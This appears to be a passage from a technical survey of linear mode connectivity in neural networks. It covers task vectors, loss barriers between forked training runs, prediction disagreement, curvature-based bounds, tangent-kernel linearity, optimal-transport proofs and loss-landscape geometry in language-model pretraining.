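For different tasks, a common method uses task vectors. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights, W₁ − W₀. Adding several task vectors to the pretrained model can give it several skills at once:

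W = W₀ + s · [(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₀)]

When s is ½, W₀ cancels out and the result is the midpoint between the two fine-tuned models. When s is 1, the result is W₁ + W₂ − W₀, which is generally not on the line between them, so a low barrier along that line does not guarantee that this model will perform well.

Crisostomi interprets task vectors as approximate gradients, which helps explain why adding them can work. If each model takes one step of gradient descent from W₀ with learning rate h, its task vector is −h times the gradient for its task. Adding these vectors to W₀ gives exactly the same weights as one step on the summed loss. Over many steps, each model's gradients depend on its own earlier steps, so the match is only approximate.

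An engineer can also use interpolation to choose how a model behaves. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* mixes two versions of Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights. One answers quickly, and the other writes out long reasoning first. Across five mathematics tests, the quick version averaged 78.4% and the reasoning version 88.2%. A mixture weighted 70% toward the reasoning version scored 89.9% and wrote about a quarter less text than the reasoning version.

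The paper attributes this to linear mode connectivity, citing a cosine similarity above 0.99 between corresponding layers of the two versions. That similarity doesn't measure the barrier. Fine-tuning usually changes weights by a small fraction of their size, so two models from the same base can have a similarity near 1 and still have a barrier between them. The smooth rise in accuracy is better evidence that these two versions can be mixed. Mixing doesn't always bring a gain, however. In a second pair of models, with seven billion weights, the 70% mixture averaged 66.2%, slightly below the reasoning version's 67.3%.

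## Predictions and accuracy of linearly connected networks

When two networks are linearly connected, every network on the line between them is about as accurate as the two endpoints, but the endpoints may still make different predictions. For example, suppose two copies of ResNet-20 each mislabel 8.3% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or 830 images. They agree on every image if they make the same errors, and disagree on 1,660 if their errors fall on different images. The error barrier could be zero in either case.

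### Other ways to compare two copies

Frankle and colleagues also compared the copies of their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in four other ways:

- the distance between the two sets of weights
- the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two sets of weights but not on their size
- the number of images that the copies label differently
- the distance between the copies' losses, listed image by image

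For full networks, none of these measures changed noticeably at the fork step where the barrier vanished. The cosine distance and the weight distance both shrank gradually as the fork moved later. The number of images that the two copies labelled differently stayed about the same at nearly every fork step, and fell slowly only for late forks of the ResNet-20 variants with a low learning rate or a warm-up. The losses followed much the same pattern. Two copies of ResNet-20 forked at step 2,000 therefore disagree about as often as two copies forked at step 0, although the barrier is below 2 points for the later fork and about 82 for the earlier one.

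When Frankle and colleagues rewound a pruned ResNet-20 to step 0, its copies disagreed on about 1,100 test images, as many as copies of randomly pruned networks did. When they rewound it to step 1,000, by which point the pruned network was stable, the copies disagreed on only about 350.

Some of the drop in disagreement comes from better accuracy, because two networks that both classify an image correctly must agree on it. At step 0 the copies had an error of about 11%, or 1,100 mistakes each, so they could disagree on at most 2,200 images. At step 1,000 the error was 8.5% and the maximum was 1,700. Disagreement fell from 50% of the maximum to 21%. If the share had stayed at 50%, the copies would still have disagreed on 850 images at step 1,000. The stable sparse copies therefore behave more alike than their better accuracy alone explains, which fits the finding of Evci and colleagues that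 lottery tickets return to the solution they came from.

### Copies in the same basin

Fort and colleagues corrected for accuracy in another way. They divided the number of disagreements by the number to expect from two networks with the same error rates whose mistakes are unrelated. For error rates p and p′ and K classes, the expected share of images is

Z = p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p) + pp′(K − 2)/(K − 1).

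The first two terms cover images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. The last covers images that both get wrong with different labels. A score of 1 means that the networks' mistakes are independent, and 0 means that the networks always agree. For the sparse ResNet-20, the score is about 0.53 between unstable copies and 0.22 between stable ones, so the two corrections lead to the same conclusion.

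With this score, Fort and colleagues found that copies in the same basin made noticeably different predictions, though they differed less than copies in separate basins. Even after the barrier had reached zero, copies forked later made more similar predictions. These measurements come from the runs at a constant learning rate, which lasted long enough for the differences to level off, so neither shorter training nor a falling learning rate explains the trend.

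The two studies report different results for full networks. Frankle and colleagues found that disagreement between the copies' predictions barely depended on the fork step, while Fort and colleagues found that it dropped for later forks, including in runs with the usual cuts to the learning rate. The reason is unclear. Correcting for accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference, because copies of a full network should reach about the same accuracy wherever they fork. In both studies, copies without a barrier still differ in their predictions.

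### A region spanned by many runs

Instability analysis usually compares copies in pairs. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, reports experiments from 2022 that forked one network into many copies and mixed all of them at once:

W = a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + … + a_P W_P,

where the proportions a₁ to a_P are at least zero and add up to 1. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the copies: a line segment for two copies, a triangle for three, and a solid with P corners for P copies. The networks included a LeNet and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and a network trained on a regression task.

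When the fork came late enough, nearly every random mixture had a lower training loss than the nearest corner. Random changes to a corner's weights almost always raised the loss, so the improvement depended on moving towards the other copies. The hull was also not a thin sliver. It extended in as many dimensions as its number of corners allowed, even with more than 300 copies of LeNet. (Juneja and colleagues found the opposite in fine-tuned BERT models, where the loss rose slightly inside triangles.)

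Yunis found that the corners of a hull did not all label the same training images correctly. The share of images that every corner got right was well below the accuracy of a typical corner, and the share that every corner of several different hulls got right was lower still. This can happen only when the networks do not fit their training data perfectly, because networks with 100% training accuracy agree on every training image.

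Counting the images that all the networks get right exaggerates how different any two of them are. If ten networks are each right on 90% of the images and their mistakes are independent, all ten are right on only 35%. For twenty such networks the figure is 12%, whether or not they come from separate hulls. The overlap between hulls is therefore smaller partly because it counts more networks. The comparison shows that the corners of a hull compute different functions, but it is a poor measure of how much more networks differ between hulls than within one. The normalized score of Fort and colleagues measures that better.

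### Why a low line can join networks that disagree

Fort and colleagues tried replacing the network with a linear approximation, in which the output scores change in proportion to the weights. For copies forked late, this approximation roughly reproduced the test error across the plane through the two copies and their parent. For copies forked early, it failed. If the scores f(W) are close to linear in the weights between two copies, then

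f(½W₁ + ½W₂) ≈ ½ f(W₁) + ½ f(W₂).

The middle mixture then gives roughly the average of the two copies' scores. Suppose a positive score means "cat" and both copies score the same two photographs of cats. The first copy gives them 3 and −1, and the second gives them −1 and 3. Each copy gets one photograph wrong, but the average score is 1 for each photograph, so the mixture gets both right.

Cross-entropy loss is convex in the scores, so the loss of the averaged scores is never higher than the average of the two losses. If the scores change steadily along the line, the loss will stay low there, even if the scores at the two ends are quite different. This could also explain why Yunis found that mixtures inside the hull were more accurate than the networks at its corners.

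### Internal differences and ensembles

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks to give one prediction. Ensembles gain accuracy when their members make different mistakes, so ensembling two copies tests whether they differ in a useful way. Kwok and colleagues ensembled each pair of original and altered copies by averaging their scores.

Angular CKA compares the hidden outputs of two copies. For each copy, it measures how similar the hidden outputs are for every pair of images in a sample, here 1,000 images, and then compares the two sets of similarities. The result is an angle, from 0 when the sets match to 90 degrees when they are unrelated. Among the ResNet copies, pairs with a larger angle made more accurate ensembles and also tended to have higher barriers. For BERT models fine-tuned on two language tasks, the angle also rose with the barrier.

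For vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, however, ensembles of less similar copies were no more accurate than ensembles of more similar ones. Kwok and colleagues suggest this may relate to a 1996 finding that averaging weights and averaging predictions can perform similarly. They don't test the idea, and it doesn't explain why larger internal differences between copies would bring no benefit.

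One possible reason is that networks can make the same predictions with different hidden outputs, as *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) points out for deep linear networks. Suppose a task has two unrelated inputs, x₁ and x₂, with equal variance, and the right output is x₁. One network's hidden layer holds x₁ and 0. Another's holds x₁ and x₂, and its output layer gives x₂ zero weight. Both networks are right on every input, but the angular CKA between their hidden layers is 45 degrees, halfway between identical and unrelated.

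Ensemble gains can also be large when barriers are low. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) asks whether an ensemble whose members all lie in one basin can match an ensemble of separately trained networks. Finding such an ensemble directly proved difficult, so the study used a separately trained ensemble to guide the search for an equivalent one within a single basin. Kwok and colleagues cite the study as evidence that one basin can hold as much diversity as separately trained networks have. If so, copies forked late make weak ensembles because training doesn't lead them to the more varied solutions in their basin.

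### Barriers and the features a network uses

Two networks can reach the same accuracy by relying on different features of an image, such as the shape of an object or its background. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) defines two networks as mechanistically similar if they are unaffected by the same changes to the input. If changing the background raises one network's loss but not the other's, the networks are dissimilar.

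One experiment created dissimilar networks by adding a 3-by-3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, with a position that depended on the label. A ResNet-18 trained on these images learned to use the box to predict the label. Moving the box to a random position substantially reduced this network's accuracy but did not affect a ResNet-18 trained without boxes.

Lubana and colleagues could easily join these two networks by a curved path with low loss, but every straight line between them had a barrier, even after they matched the neurons. The loss did not stay low along the curved paths on images with the box moved or removed. Networks partway along a curved path therefore differ in which feature they use, although the loss on the original type of image hardly changes.

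Lubana and colleagues conclude that two networks must rely on different features if a barrier remains between them after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order. The two students in the example based on Zhan and colleagues' analysis are an exception, since they have a barrier that reordering can't remove but respond identically to any change to the input. The conclusion would hold only if different ways of splitting a neuron's work also counted as a symmetry.

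The rule also works in only one direction, since a barrier implies different features but networks without a barrier may or may not share the same ones. In the same paper, Lubana and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on clean data may not remove a network's reliance on a misleading feature, because fine-tuned networks usually remain linearly connected to the pretrained network. The missing barrier is a reason to suspect that the reliance remains, but only testing the fine-tuned network on altered images can confirm it. They also propose a fine-tuning method that moves the network to where a barrier separates it from the original. On their artificial data sets, this method reduced reliance on misleading features more than other recent methods did.

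Their two networks differed because they were trained on different images, so the experiment doesn't show how often SGD noise alone leads copies to use different features. The BERT runs of Juneja and colleagues, which split into groups that rely on different shortcuts, are closer to a test of SGD noise alone.

Networks can even give identical outputs on all the training data and still differ elsewhere. If one corner pixel is black in every training image, a network's weights from that pixel can take any value without changing its outputs on those images. Training loss is constant along the line between two networks that differ only in these weights, but the networks may label an image with a bright corner differently. *Flat oceans* looks for all the directions in weight space that leave the outputs on a given data set unchanged, provided that no neuron switches on or off. In the second and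 third hidden layers of networks trained on MNIST, these made up 16% to 64% of all directions once the networks fitted their data well.

### Whether a barrier signals poor training

In 2015, Goodfellow and co-workers found that the loss fell steadily along a straight line from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights. They took this as a sign that the training problem was fairly easy, and many later papers relied on the idea. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, tested whether the shape of the loss along this line predicts how well a network performs. They changed one part of the training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a time and compared the loss along the line with the test accuracy, usually over 10 runs.

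| Change to training | Loss from start to finish of the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on ImageNet | Falls steadily | Higher |
| Fewer training images | Falls steadily | Lower |
| Pretraining on random labels, without weight decay | Rises to a higher barrier | Lower |
| More weight decay than usual | Stays flat, then drops near the end | Lower |
| Constant learning rate of 0.01 | Stays flat, then drops near the end | Higher |
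| Constant learning rate of 0.1 or 0.001 | Falls steadily | Lower |

The loss fell steadily along the line from the starting weights to the trained weights both with pretraining, which improved accuracy, and with training on fewer images, which reduced it. The standard amount of weight decay gave the best accuracy of the amounts tested, although the loss stayed flat along most of the line. Reducing weight decay to a fifth of that amount made the loss fall steadily but lowered the accuracy. Vlaar and Frankle concluded that the shape of the loss along the line doesn't reliably predict test accuracy. The distance between the starting and trained weights didn't reliably predict that shape.

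They also trained networks from the peak of a barrier, using runs without weight decay that had a barrier on the line between their starting and trained weights. Although the loss at the peak was higher than at a random start, training from there was faster and reached better accuracy than training from scratch. The line from the peak to the newly trained weights had no barrier.

These results don't carry over directly to instability analysis, because they concern lines from random to trained weights rather than lines between two trained copies. A line from random weights starts at a network with chance accuracy, so its shape depends on where along the line accuracy improves. When both ends are trained copies, the networks there are already accurate, and the barrier measures how much the error rises between them.

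The caution about optimization does carry over, because neither kind of line follows the path that training takes. A high loss on the line therefore doesn't mean that there was an obstacle to training. For example, the copies of ResNet-20 forked at step 0 train well despite the barrier between them.

Kwok and colleagues found no link between the barrier and either the final training loss or the test accuracy of their ResNets. This is limited evidence because they chose training times that brought every recipe to between 88% and 90% test accuracy. In very sparse networks, however, barriers and lower accuracy occur together.

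Vlaar and Frankle found that interpolating a whole network at once can hide barriers in individual blocks of layers. They moved one block at a time from its starting weights to its trained weights and kept the rest of the network trained. Some blocks had barriers and others showed a steady fall in loss, although the loss for the whole network stayed flat until near the end of the line. Deeper ResNets tended to have higher barriers for single blocks, and also better accuracy. Lowering the starting learning rate for the blocks with barriers removed the barriers but made the finished network substantially less accurate.

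## Mathematical explanations of connected and unconnected runs

A loss barrier can appear between two trained copies only if the loss curves downwards somewhere along the line between them. If the loss is convex along the whole line, it never rises above the chord, the straight line joining the loss values at the two ends.

### Curvature and the height of a barrier

Let d = W₁ − W₂ be the difference between the two copies' weights, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If α runs from 0 to 1 along the line between the copies, the second derivative of the loss with respect to α is dᵀHd. Dividing it by |d|², the squared distance between the copies, gives the curvature in the direction of d.

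If the loss is quadratic, H is the same everywhere, and the gap between the loss and the chord is

L(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − αL(W₁) − (1 − α)L(W₂) = −½ α(1 − α) dᵀHd.

If the loss is quadratic, the loss at the midpoint minus the mean loss of the two copies is −dᵀHd/8, where d is the difference between their weights and H is the Hessian of the loss. For a single weight w with loss w² and copies at −1 and 1, H is 2 and d has size 2, so the formula gives −1. This matches a direct calculation, since the loss is 0 at the midpoint and 1 at both copies.

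In a real network H changes along the line. Suppose the curvature in the direction of d never falls below −c. Adding ½c|d|²α² to the loss then gives a curve that bends upwards everywhere and so stays below its own chord. Subtracting the added term again leaves

barrier above the chord ≤ max over α of ½c|d|²α(1 − α) = c|d|²/8.

For example, suppose two trained copies of a two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)² are at (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). The curvature along the line between them is 2.25 at each copy and falls to −1.125 at the midpoint. The squared distance between the copies is 4.5, so the barrier can be at most 1.125 × 4.5/8, or about 0.63. The actual barrier is about 0.32.

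Because the distance is squared, copies that are far apart can have a barrier with very little downward curvature. Speck and Shepard's GPT-2 models with one altered row of text ended 235 apart, with a barrier of 0.148. A barrier of that height at that distance requires a curvature of only about −0.00002 somewhere on the line. By comparison, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 becomes unstable at an upward curvature of 20.

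The downward bending that produces a barrier can be slight and confined to one direction. This may be why Yunis, who found a low-loss hull spanned by many forked runs, saw no obvious change in simple measures of convexity at the point in training where copies begin to end up in the same hull. Curvature can also rise between two stable ResNet copies without any barrier, as *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* reports, because upward curvature and curvature in directions other than d can't produce one.

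The derivation assumes a smooth loss, but the loss of a ReLU network has kinks. A kink that bends the loss downwards acts like large negative curvature at a single point.

### Estimating the barrier from its two ends

Singh and colleagues, who picture training as two walkers descending a ridged mountainside in fog, also propose a formula for the height of the ridge between them. They treat each trained copy as the bottom of a bowl. Each bowl predicts how far the loss has risen by the midpoint, and they average the two predictions:

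estimated midpoint barrier = dᵀ(H₁ + H₂)d / 16,

where H₁ and H₂ are the Hessians at the two copies. If they are equal, the estimate is dᵀHd/8, the quadratic formula with the opposite sign. The two formulas don't conflict, because a single quadratic bowl can't have two separate bottoms with a rise between them. The estimate combines two bowls, and the loss must bend over somewhere between them.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the bend with a loss that has two minima:

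L(θ) = (θ − 1)²(θ + 1)².

The curvature is 8 at both minima and the squared distance between them is 4, so the formula gives an estimated barrier of 4. The true barrier is 1. The estimate is still four times too large when the minima are closer together, because with minima at −a and a, the estimate is 4a⁴ and the barrier is a⁴.

The error has a general cause. The slope along the line is zero at both ends, so the upward and downward bending in between must cancel exactly. If the curvature barely changed along the line, it would have to be near zero throughout, and there would be no barrier. The barrier comes from the change in curvature, which the formula omits.

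Singh and colleagues found that the formula gave barriers of roughly the right size for ResNet-20 copies forked at different epochs, although the copies were far enough apart for the neglected terms to matter. The formula did better when they interpolated one layer at a time and left the other layers as trained. On a ResNet-18 without batch normalization, with curvature computed from the whole training set, its predictions closely followed the measured barriers. A good match required both the distance and the curvature.

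The toy loss gives no reason to expect such a good fit, so the result may depend on how the curvature of these particular networks changes between copies. The formula also needs both copies to be fully trained, and by then a researcher could measure the barrier directly. Singh and colleagues leave open whether anything measured early in training predicts the barrier's final height.

They extend the toy loss with two more minima, at −1.5 and 1.5, to show how barriers of different heights could arise. If the extra factors are multiplied in the same way, the barrier is about 5.1 between −1 and 1 and 0.15 between 1 and 1.5. The ridge is then high between distant solutions and low between neighbouring ones, as in the mountainside picture.

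### Networks whose outputs are nearly linear in their weights

The usual losses are convex in the network's outputs, so any negative curvature must come from how the outputs depend on the weights. *Flat oceans* writes the Hessian of the squared error as the sum of a positive semidefinite part and a part that multiplies the network's errors by the second derivatives of its outputs. The second part is zero if the outputs are linear in the weights or the errors are zero.

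In the two-weight network, the output at (1.25, 1.25) is too high by 0.5625, and the second derivative of ab along the line is −1. The second part is therefore 2 × 0.5625 × (−1) = −1.125, which is all of the curvature at that point.

Suppose that from the fork step k onwards, the outputs are linear in the weights:

f(W) = f(W_k) + J(W − W_k),

where J holds the first derivatives of the outputs at the fork. Each mixture of two copies then outputs the same mixture of their outputs, so a convex loss has no barrier above the chord, however far apart the copies end.

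The barrier can be small even if the outputs are only approximately linear. If every output score of a mixed network is within δ of the mixture of the copies' scores, the network's cross-entropy loss differs by at most 2δ from the loss of that mixture. A deviation of 0.05 therefore gives a barrier of at most 0.1.

The argument doesn't carry over directly to classification error, because error jumps when a different class gets the highest score and is not convex in the scores. Suppose a positive score means "cat", and two copies score the same two photographs of cats, one giving them 1 and −3 and the other −3 and 1. Each copy gets one photograph right, but the middle mixture scores both at −1 and gets both wrong. The error rises from 50% to 100%, while the average loss falls from 1.68 to 1.31.

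Linear scores limit how far the error can rise. If both copies label an image correctly, the right label has the highest score in every mixture, so a mixture can be wrong only on images that at least one copy gets wrong. The error barrier is therefore at most the average error of the two copies, which is 8.3 points for ResNet-20. Linear scores would rule out the 82-point barrier between copies forked at step 0, but they wouldn't guarantee a barrier below the 2-point cutoff. They would also rule out any barrier on training images that both copies label correctly.

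### Measuring linearity with the tangent kernel

Researchers test for linearity with the tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the output for another. For inputs x and x′ it is

κ(x, x′) = J(x) J(x′)ᵀ,

where J(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs for x with respect to every weight. If the outputs are linear in the weights, these derivatives never change, and neither does the kernel. In the two-weight network with input 1, the kernel is a² + b². It is 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and 3.125 at the midpoint, so that network is not linear along the line.

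Very wide networks are nearly linear in their parameters. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) shows that in a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and a linear output layer, the second derivatives of the output shrink as 1/√m while the kernel stays the same size. Quadrupling the width therefore halves the second derivatives without making the network less responsive to training.

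Fort and colleagues measured how fast the kernel changed in ResNet-20, a network of ordinary width, by comparing kernels 0.4 epochs apart with a distance that ignores overall size. The kernel's speed fell together with the barrier between forked copies during the first few epochs. After the barrier vanished, the speed settled at a low value above zero, even in runs with a constant learning rate.

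The rapid early change fits the linearization argument. The continued change afterwards means the network never became exactly linear, so Fort and colleagues tested how much that mattered. They trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation, and continued training. Switching at epoch 3 or 4 gave at most a third of the error from switching at the random starting weights. But the linear version matched the full network's final accuracy only if the switch came at epoch 30 to 90 of 200, long after the copies had become linearly connected.

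The two results are easier to reconcile at a low learning rate. When Fort and colleagues continued training the full network with very small steps, its advantage over the linear version disappeared at about the same epoch as the barrier. From that epoch on, a linear approximation describes slow training well but not training at the usual rate. Connected copies of a normally trained network can therefore be close to linear only in a loose sense, and the argument applies to them only to the extent that outputs change linearly along the line between them.

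*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* found that later changes in the kernel are confined to what it calls a narrow cone. The kernel's distance from its state at step 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 grew at first and then stayed nearly constant. Switching to linear training later generally gave better test accuracy, so these changes are still useful.

In the same study, the kernel of ResNet-20 settled between steps 100 and 500. Using a similar learning rate schedule, Frankle and colleagues found that ResNet-20 first became stable when forked at step 2,000. So the kernel may settle before training becomes stable to SGD noise, although the two studies used different tests.

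### Proofs for very wide networks

Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, proved that two separately trained networks can be linearly connected once their neurons have been matched, as the permutation conjecture predicts. Their main theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of N neurons, whose output is the average of what the neurons contribute. The proof has three steps:

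1. If N is large and the learning rate is small, the neurons hardly affect one another during training. The weights of the N trained neurons then look like N independent draws from one distribution, which is the same for both networks.
2. Two large sets of draws from the same distribution can be paired so that partners are close together. Finding the cheapest pairing is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest cost.
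3. Averaging two nearly identical neurons gives a neuron much like both, so every mixture of the networks outputs nearly the same mixture of their outputs.

The last step repeats the linearization argument, except that the outputs change evenly along the line because the neurons are similar, not because the derivatives are nearly constant. For any chosen tolerance and probability, the result holds if the network is wide enough and the learning rate is small enough for that width.

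The required width can be enormous. If each neuron has n weights, the distance between partners shrinks roughly as N^(−1/n), so halving it takes 2ⁿ times as many neurons, or 1,024 times as many for n = 10. For deeper networks, Ferbach and colleagues found that the width needed in each layer grows as

(1/ε)^(width needed in the previous layer),

where ε is the tolerance. Ignoring constants, five inputs and a tolerance of 0.1 would need 100,000 neurons in the first hidden layer and 10^100,000 in the next. They also proved that matching independently drawn neurons can't do much better unless the weights lie close to a space of fewer dimensions.

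The assumptions exclude much of ordinary training. The theorem for trained networks requires independent starting weights and a bounded activation function such as the sigmoid, which rules out standard ReLU. For deeper networks, the neurons within each layer must remain independent. This is true at random starting weights, but nobody has shown that it stays true after training. Ferbach and colleagues note that earlier experiments found barriers between untrained networks that disappeared only after enough training, so the theorem for deeper networks seems to apply only far beyond practical widths.

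They tested how dimension affects barriers in networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained on MNIST. Barriers were generally higher when the weights spread over more dimensions. The pattern was less clear at the highest learning rate, and they left out the results for Adam because those were also less clear.

The theorem does little to explain why the fork step matters. With small steps and many neurons, a neuron's path depends almost entirely on its starting weights, and differences in data order average out. Two copies forked at step 0 should therefore stay close together, but ResNet-20 copies forked at that step end with the highest possible barrier. Explaining the change from unstable to stable requires including the large steps and limited width that the proof excludes.

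Other proofs allow curved paths. One of them, *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026), extends Freeman and Bruna's result from squared error to losses such as binary cross-entropy.

### Large regions where the outputs stay constant

Copies could also be connected because moving from one to the other hardly changes what the network computes on the training data. *Flat oceans* gives that name to convex regions of weight space in which the outputs on a chosen data set stay constant, exactly or within a tolerance. Any straight line between two points of such a region stays inside it. If the outputs change by at most ε, and the network's typical error is e, the squared-error loss changes by at most

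2eε + ε².

With e = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.000021.

Much of this freedom comes from neurons that respond to only some of the images. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for the rest, so its incoming weights can change in any way that affects only its input for those other images, as long as the change doesn't activate it for any of them. In a network with 64 neurons per layer, the weights could typically move about 300 times further within the flat region than in a random direction before the outputs changed noticeably.

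*Flat oceans* includes a preliminary test on forked runs trained on MNIST until epoch 500. Most pairs of copies had low loss along the line between them, while separately trained networks had much larger barriers. In the convolutional networks, copies shared about 60% of the directions that left their outputs unchanged when forked at epoch 50, and about 75% when forked at epoch 250.

But the copies didn't lie in one flat region. For fully connected networks forked at epoch 350, only about a third of the length of d remained after projecting it onto the flat directions of one copy and then of the other. For convolutional networks forked at epoch 200, 44% remained. Squaring these fractions shows that the flat directions common to both copies account for at most about 11% and 20% of the squared distance, respectively. Most of the difference between the copies is therefore in directions that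 can change the outputs. On test images, the outputs did vary visibly along the line, so constant outputs can explain only part of the connection.

Along the line between two copies, many more neurons also stayed switched on or off for the same images than along the line between separately trained networks. Fewer switches reduce one source of nonlinearity, which could keep the outputs closer to an even mixture of the copies' outputs. *Flat oceans* does not explain how training produces this agreement. The test used small networks on an easy data set, and it compared shared regions only for copies that split late in training.

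### From sharp to flat in language models

For language models, the available evidence is about the loss landscape around a single run. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models with 93 million and 170 million weights and tracked the largest curvatures of the loss. The curvature was very low at the random starting weights, jumped after the first update, and then fell sharply early in pretraining. The loss curve along a random direction widened over the same period.

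They relate this to the stability of training. The gap between two nearby runs on identical data shrinks only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss, adjusted for the optimizer's separate step size for each weight. The same limit applies to a single weight in a bowl-shaped loss. Early in pretraining the limit is low. When Zhou and colleagues cut the warm-up to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled near the end of the warm-up. Higher peak learning rates needed proportionally longer warm-ups, except at the highest rate they tried.

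A small difference between two copies should therefore grow most easily during the sharp early period, which would give language models a chaotic phase like that of image classifiers. But Zhou and colleagues did not fork runs or measure barriers, and the width of the loss along a random direction is weak evidence about the loss along the line between two trained copies. They also point out that earlier studies of small networks usually found curvature rising early in training, so flattening can't be a general explanation of why networks become stable.

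For late training, they calculate how likely a run is to settle in each of several basins. Let Lᵢ be the lowest loss in basin i and Hᵢ the Hessian at that point. The probability is proportional to

exp(−Lᵢ/τ − ½ log det Hᵢ),

where τ measures the noise and is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The determinant is larger for a narrower basin. Suppose basin A is 0.02 lower than basin B, but its log determinant is higher by 4. With τ = 0.02, training is about 2.7 times as likely to settle in the wider basin B. With τ = 0.005, it is about 7.4 times as likely to settle in the deeper basin A. In their experiments, smaller mini-batches did lead to wider basins and larger ones to deeper basins.

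The formula gives the probabilities after unlimited training with very small steps, when a run has had time to move between basins. But copies of a stable image classifier forked after the first few epochs stay in one basin for the rest of training. If language models also settle early, noise late in training could affect where a run ends within its basin but would rarely move it to another.
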